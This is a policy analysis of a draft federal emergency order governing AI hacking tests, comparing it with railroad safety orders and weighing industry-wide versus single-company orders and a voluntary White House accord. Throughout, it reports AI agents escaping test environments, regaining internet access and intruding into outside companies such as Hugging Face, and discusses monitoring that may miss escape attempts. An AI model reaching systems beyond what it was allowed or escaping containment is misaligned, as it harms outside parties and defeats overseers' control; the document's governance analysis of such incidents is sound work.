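The check would probably have prevented the cases at Irregular. Claude's instructions stated that it had no internet access, but nobody had confirmed this. The engineer at Nantes made a similar mistake when he tested his hand brakes with the air brakes still on.

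The order would probably not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had tested its environment and its agents got out through flaws that nobody knew about. For failures of that kind, the order relies on its requirement that someone be able to see and stop the agents.

### A second person, a record and a pause after trouble

> 5. Whoever sets up a covered test must tell a qualified employee of the developer, who did not work on the setup, which systems the agent may reach, which safeguards are off, the result of the check, and who can stop the test. That employee must confirm these details in writing before the test starts. The developer and the tester must keep the record for two years.

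For this step, the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) relied on dispatchers. Railroads already employed them, and crews in some places already had to report to them after resetting a switch. FRA also expected the report itself to help, because employees would have to think through what they had done to describe it. AI companies have security teams, but no common practice of testers reporting to someone before each test.

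The clause addresses what Anthropic called a misunderstanding with Irregular about internet access. It is stricter than FRA's version because the second person must sign and cannot have worked on the setup.

Records matter more for AI tests than for trains because a runaway train is obvious at once, while a problem in an AI test can go unnoticed for months. Anthropic found an April intrusion in July, and only because it had kept its transcripts. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary aimed at companies that buy tests, argues that every test should leave a receipt so that the buyer can learn months later whether its test was run through a faulty setup.

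> 6. If an agent reaches an outside system without permission, or an unexplained failure interrupts a covered test, the company must stop all tests in that environment. It may restart them only after a qualified person has found the cause and inspected the environment. The company must tell the Secretary and the owner of the outside system within 72 hours. After August 31, no company may run a covered test until it has searched its records back to January 1 and reported every earlier case.

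Emergency Order 28 required an inspection after firefighters had been on a train. OpenAI's experience closely resembles the situation that rule addressed. On July 4 its agents' activity brought down an internal service, and the company repaired the service and resumed its hacking tests. The leaders handling the response did not know the significance of what another team had seen in May. Agents had regained internet access by July 8 and were inside Hugging Face's systems three days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several such signs.

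The search of past records would give the Secretary the evidence that was lacking when the finding was written. It corresponds to FRA's instruction to review hand-brake numbers. Two weeks should be enough for a company that keeps transcripts, because Anthropic began its search on July 23 and found all three incidents by the next day.

The clause would also have revealed Google's case at least 18 days before the public heard of it. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google said it had no need to announce the matter because its safety checks had worked as intended. A duty to report every unauthorized access would take that decision away from the company. The ban on further tests gives the reporting duty a firmer legal basis, as the ban on oil trains did in the 2014 notification order.

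### Special approval

> 7. A company may ask the Secretary to approve a different precaution. The Secretary must answer within 10 days and may approve it only if it is at least as safe as what this order requires.

FRA gave these decisions to its chief safety officer, who had engineers and inspectors to advise him. A hand brake's holding force can also be measured in pounds. The Secretary of Commerce would need staff who could compare two ways of containing an AI agent without an accepted unit of measurement.

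The first requests would probably be for tests that need the internet. Lahav and the AI Security Institute have both argued that controlled access to real online environments may be the best way to measure some models' hacking ability. But the Institute's own test shows the risk, and the Institute changed its procedures afterward, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026). A reasonable approval might allow access to listed sites whose owners had agreed, with a person watching throughout.

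In other requests, developers might offer to keep more safeguards on. OpenAI found that its agents could be more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software of ChatGPT, its consumer product. That reduction would easily meet the standard. But developers switch safeguards off in these tests to find out what the model can do without them, so a test with more safeguards on may not answer that question.

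### Notice, deadlines and penalties

> 8. Each company must give this order to every employee and contractor who sets up, runs or monitors covered tests, with the name of the person who can stop a test.
>
> 9. The check in clause 4 and the pause in clause 6 apply immediately. Companies must comply with the rest by September 16, 2026.
>
> 10. A company that violates this order or its own written plan is liable to a civil penalty of up to $1 million a day, or $50,000 a day if it has fewer than 100 employees.

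The duty to notify employees is the easiest to copy, because the notice would reach far fewer people than the 100,000 railroad employees FRA counted. A named contact might have helped the OpenAI staff who saw something wrong in May.

The draft allows 30 days for plans, the same time FRA gave railroads. Developers could realistically start the check immediately, because Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day it found the first suspicious records.

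Both penalty figures are invented. FRA could threaten $105,000 because a statute already set that amount. Its penalty also applied when a railroad broke its own plan, which made the plan enforceable even without approval. An AI regulator has no such amount until Congress sets one. The much higher maximums in the two bills would make sense for the largest developers, but not for a company like Irregular, which has raised $80 million from investors. A fine of $10 million a day would use that up in eight days.

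### Review and expiry

> 11. A company may petition against this order at any time. If the Secretary has not decided the petition within 30 days, the order lapses for that company unless the Secretary finds in writing that the hazard continues. The Secretary will accept public comments until October 16, 2026. This order ends on February 13, 2027, unless the Secretary renews it after publishing a summary of the reports received under clause 6.

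FRA's Emergency Order 28 covers review in a few lines because the statute and FRA's regulations already set out the procedure. For AI, someone would have to write that procedure, and PHMSA took more than three years to finish its own after Congress gave it emergency order power. Under the draft, an undecided petition can end the order only for the company that filed it, whereas the hazardous-materials and pipeline regulations might let one undecided petition end an order for everyone.

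Unlike Emergency Order 28, the draft expires 180 days after it is issued, and the Secretary would need evidence to renew it. Suppose companies reported the results of their checks as well as their incidents, and 3,000 checks found no open connection. The Secretary could then be 95 percent confident that the true failure rate was no more than about one in 1,000, and could reasonably drop the weekly check.

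The same reports would be much less useful for judging the risk that an agent finds its own way out. OpenAI's environment had passed its tests, so thousands of clean checks would not rule out an escape by the next model. To assess that risk, the Secretary would have to look at how often the monitoring caught an agent trying to escape. A low count could mean either that agents had stopped trying or that the monitoring had missed them.

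## Would an industry-wide order work better than orders to single AI developers?

The draft order would put a developer whose agents had never left a test environment under the same terms as OpenAI. The Secretary could instead have sent an order to OpenAI alone, the day after the company announced the Hugging Face attack, and let other developers decide for themselves how to respond. Which would have been better depends on how widely developers share the hazard, what a company loses when it has to slow down alone, and what happens if the government gets the order wrong.

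### Preventing the second accident

The best reason to bind every developer is that several may be doing the same dangerous thing, as Amtrak was when FRA corrected only Metro-North. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, similarly argued that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it, because milder incidents had occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic.

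The 2026 incidents only partly support him. The intrusions from Irregular's test environment happened in the spring, so an order issued in July could have revealed them sooner but not prevented them. Anthropic also started searching its records two days after OpenAI's announcement, without being ordered to.

The value of an industry-wide order depends on how evenly the risk is spread across developers. The table uses invented figures for five developers. In one column, each has a 4 percent chance of causing a serious accident in a year. In the other, one developer has a 20 percent chance and the other four have a 1 percent chance each.

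| Chance of at least one accident in a year | Danger spread evenly | Danger mostly at one developer |
|---|---|---|
| No order | 18% | 23% |
| Order that removes the danger at one developer (the worst, if they differ) | 15% | 4% |
| Order that halves the danger at all five | 10% | 12% |

In the first weeks after an accident, a regulator may not know which column describes the industry. The Hugging Face attack partly fits both. OpenAI missed warnings, which was its own failure. But its agents also escaped from an environment that the company had tested, and rivals' models may soon be able to do the same.

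### Losing ground by slowing down alone

A developer under a single-company order has to stop or slow down while its rivals continue. Several developers have indicated that this matters to them. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that under the new policy the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In a July letter, employees of AI companies asked for government help in setting a common pace.

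Amodei told a television interviewer in June that a pause would work only if all the relevant AI developers and countries agreed to it, and that they should at least try (6abc's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls for stronger regulation of AI*). His September essay called for companies in democratic countries to coordinate limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law made coordination difficult. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but still wanted it to slow down.

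On November 30, OpenAI wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that its own pause in September had hurt its competitive position, and it asked for shared standards so that cautious developers would not be at a disadvantage.

Companies sometimes slow down alone. Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei called this very substantial because the leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If a developer is three months ahead, six weeks is half its lead. A provisional order under the FRONTIER Act could last 45 days, so an order that stopped one company's training could delay it about as long as Anthropic chose to wait.

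Anthropic is testing a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research on improving later ones. Amodei wants Congress to require everyone to wait 60 to 90 days, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Anthropic may be starting small, but the difference also fits the claim that competition limits how far a company will go by itself.

### Whether to believe the developers

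All these statements come from companies that would benefit from restrictions on their rivals. *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026), a commentary in the Italian newspaper Il Foglio, called Amodei's plan a classic case of raising rivals' costs, in which a company adopts a restriction and then asks the government to impose it on competitors. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argued that the rules would crush new companies that could not afford to comply.

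The antitrust question strengthens the suspicion. Amodei asked for a waiver that would let competing developers discuss joint limits on the pace of development (Miller 2026, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao 2026) called the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse".

An industry-wide emergency order avoids part of this problem because the government sets the terms, so the companies don't have to negotiate with each other. It also ends when the hazard does. But officials would probably consult the largest developers about the wording because of their expertise, which would give those companies the first chance to shape the order.

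An order can also exempt small companies. The framework Anthropic published in June would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Thresholds like these address the complaint about start-ups fairly well, but they would also exempt a small company with a dangerous model.

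Developers who ask for an industry-wide rule do have a self-interest in it, but that doesn't make their argument false. A company would ask for the same rule whether it wanted to handicap its rivals or was afraid to slow down alone. What developers have given up without such a rule is stronger evidence, and it suggests they will accept delays of weeks.

### What careful companies would pay

An industry-wide order would burden careful developers because of a careless one's accident, though less if it exempted any company that already met its terms. A regulator can also penalize the careless company separately. Amodei also wants to keep existing civil liability, so that a company that followed the AI rules could still have to pay for harm its carelessness caused.

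In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, raised a different problem with the Act. He warned that regulation can create "a sort of false baseline of safety", where companies meet the government's standard and stop there when they might otherwise have competed on safety. His concern applies more to an industry-wide order, because every company gets the same standard. But a minimum standard helps most when a company is well below it, as MMA was with its nine hand brakes, and competition had not raised MMA's safety to Canadian National's level.

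### What happens if the order is wrong

If an order to one developer is a mistake, its customers can switch to other developers. The same mistake in an industry-wide order could leave them without an alternative, and the loss would be much more than five times as large. A hospital that keeps a second supplier's model as a backup would lose both models.

Even an order to a single company could leave some customers without a substitute. If five developers each served a fifth of the market and one shut down, the other four would each need 25 percent more computing capacity to take on its customers, and they might not have it.

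Shutting down every commercial model during a cyberattack could help the attacker, because security teams would lose access too. Amodei argues that AI systems are likely to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, called for "broad access to AI for every defender" after the attack on his company.

These arguments are strong against ordering every developer to shut down its models, but much weaker against an order about one practice. The draft order in the previous section would interrupt hacking tests without affecting customers' access, just as Emergency Order 30 slowed oil trains without stopping them. A statute could reduce the risk further by requiring officials to consider continuity of service before issuing an order, as pipeline law does.

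### Foreign developers and published weights

Thierer also pointed out that American law does not govern Chinese systems, so restrictions could put US developers at a disadvantage. That also applies to an order to one developer, but many of its customers would probably switch to another US developer. If all US developers had to stop, customers would be left with foreign models and models whose weights anyone can download.

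Amodei estimates that the leading US developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Chinese developers kept their pace, an order that stopped all US training for 45 days would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead. A 180-day stop would use up at least half of it and possibly all of it. An order that only required companies to check their test environments would use up very little.

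Anthropic's CEO wants to combine domestic rules with tighter limits on China's access to chips and data centers and better protection for US developers' weights and research secrets, according to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. He also wants to crack down on distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. These measures might preserve the US lead over China, but they would not make a foreign developer safer.

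Published weights are even harder to control. Samsung could recall the Note7, but a developer cannot recover copies of its weights from people who have downloaded them. An order to that developer, or to every developer, would come too late for that model. Officials could order US cloud companies to stop running it, which would reduce its use but not end it.

These limits are a reason to act before a developer publishes a dangerous model. A single-company order has the same limits, so they give little reason to prefer one.

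### Who decides

Ted Lieu, the Kill Switch Act's Democratic sponsor, argues that AI has moved from answering questions to taking actions, and that the government needs "clear authority and process" to shut down rogue models. Thierer doubts that officials could use such a power quickly enough to stop an intrusion. He also considers a government switch over any information technology "extraordinarily dangerous" if abused, and sees First Amendment problems in heavy-handed attempts to regulate content.

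Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, made a related criticism of Amodei's November proposals. He called the regulator a single point of failure and complained that Amodei said a lot about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would control it.

The supporters' best reply is that officials already intervene without a dedicated law. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that by mid-July, the US government had acted twice within five weeks to restrict or delay access to frontier models. A statute with a defined test, a deadline and a hearing would give companies more protection than they have now. Amodei, whose company was subject to the June export controls, wants the government to be able to block a model, but only through "a well-defined administrative process".

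An official's mistake or bad motive has a much wider effect through an industry-wide order than through an order to one company. But an official who wanted to punish a particular company could do so far more easily with an order that named only that company than with one that also stopped its rivals.

### Would separate orders to each developer do the same work?

If one official needed two working days to prepare each order (an invented figure), separate orders to all 655 railroads in 2013 would have taken about five years. Orders to five AI developers would take two weeks. If a hazard came from how the largest developers train or test their models, the government could plausibly send each of them an identical order on the same day.

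Sending the orders together would also keep one company from falling behind while the others continued training, at least at first. But if each developer had its own hearing, one that won its case on day 20 could resume training while its rivals waited for their decisions.

The larger difference is that a separate order requires evidence about the company it names, and the government may have none about a developer that has not had an accident. The government would then have to inspect the developer first, or use the outside assessments that the FRONTIER Act would allow for very large developers.

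Separate hearings would let each developer answer the evidence about its own systems, as the landowners in *Londoner* were entitled to do about their lots. Separate hearings would also protect trade secrets. If one finding rested on confidential reports from five competitors, each could ask to see the others' reports to contest the finding, and a judge would have to restrict who could read them.

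Separate orders would also give the government more chances to lose. If each of five orders had a 90 percent chance of surviving a challenge, independently of the rest, the chance that all five survived would be about 59 percent. A single loss matters if Amodei is right that one company's defection is enough to endanger the public, though it matters less if the company won by proving that its own tests were safe. A legal flaw common to all five orders would probably invalidate them all anyway.

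The number of companies an order would need to cover also depends on the hazard. Only a few companies train the largest models, but far more use AI agents. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, announced a bill in September that would have a federal standards agency write guidelines for organizations on tracking and controlling their agents, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. If the danger came from a tool that thousands of businesses used, separate orders would be as impractical as they were for railroads.

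Because only a few companies train frontier models, separate orders could do most of what an industry-wide order does, but only if the law let the government act on evidence of a shared practice. Neither July bill clearly allows this. Changing what the government must find before it issues an order would therefore help more than changing "developer" to "developers".

### Middle courses

| | Who must comply | Evidence needed at the start | What it gives up |
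|---|---|---|---|
| Industry-wide order with individual exemptions | Every developer, until it earns an exemption | A hazard that developers share | Simplicity; someone must judge each request |
| Order to one developer, with an advisory to the rest | One developer | Facts about that developer | Any hold over the others |
| Voluntary accord | Nobody, legally | None | Penalties, deadlines and a common standard |

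Exemptions from an industry-wide order reward careful companies, because a developer that can prove it has fixed the problem can resume work before its rivals. But officials must be able to judge the proof, and a wrong exemption leaves the hazard in place. Evaluators could work inside the companies and supply evidence, as bank supervisors do, but the government would have to consider who pays them. Anthropic is paying one evaluator, Accenture, $1 billion over five years, according to The American Conservative.

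FRA used **an order and an advisory** after the Metro-North derailment. An advisory might work better for AI than it did for railroads because there are so few developers. An official could write to each one, ask for a signed answer within 10 days about whether it had the same fault, and telephone those that did not reply. FRA could not have done that with every railroad. But a developer could still refuse, or decide that its case was not worth reporting, as Google did at first with the Irregular incidents.

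**The White House accord.** On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models are supposed to have four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended
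- an internal team that checks those controls
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports and makes sure the company fixes problems

The controls are meant to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", which covers the summer's incidents. The accord also goes further into company governance than an emergency order normally could, because a permanent board committee would be hard to justify in an order limited to abating a hazard. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the accord "a significant positive step", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

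However, the accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. He had dismissed the developers' calls for regulation two weeks earlier, and he called the idea that AI would destroy the world a hoax. A company that broke its promise would face no penalty under the accord itself, though it would risk embarrassment and perhaps a Federal Trade Commission claim that it had deceived its customers.

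The terms are also loose. The accord does not name a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, and the companies are to work out standards in regular meetings. None of the four layers includes a report to the government, so a company could find an intrusion and tell only its board. The railroads' 2014 agreement was voluntary too, but it set a speed in miles per hour that anyone could check and that FRA could later copy into an order.

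The companies took 70 days to sign the voluntary accord after OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack, more than twice as long as FRA took to act after Lac-Mégantic.

The accord's outside evaluators resemble the embedded evaluators Amodei proposed in September, whom he compared to supervisors who work inside banks. The political communication scholar David Karpf objected in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. Amodei wrote in November that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. The signers agreed that it "may make sense to codify" the four layers in law later.
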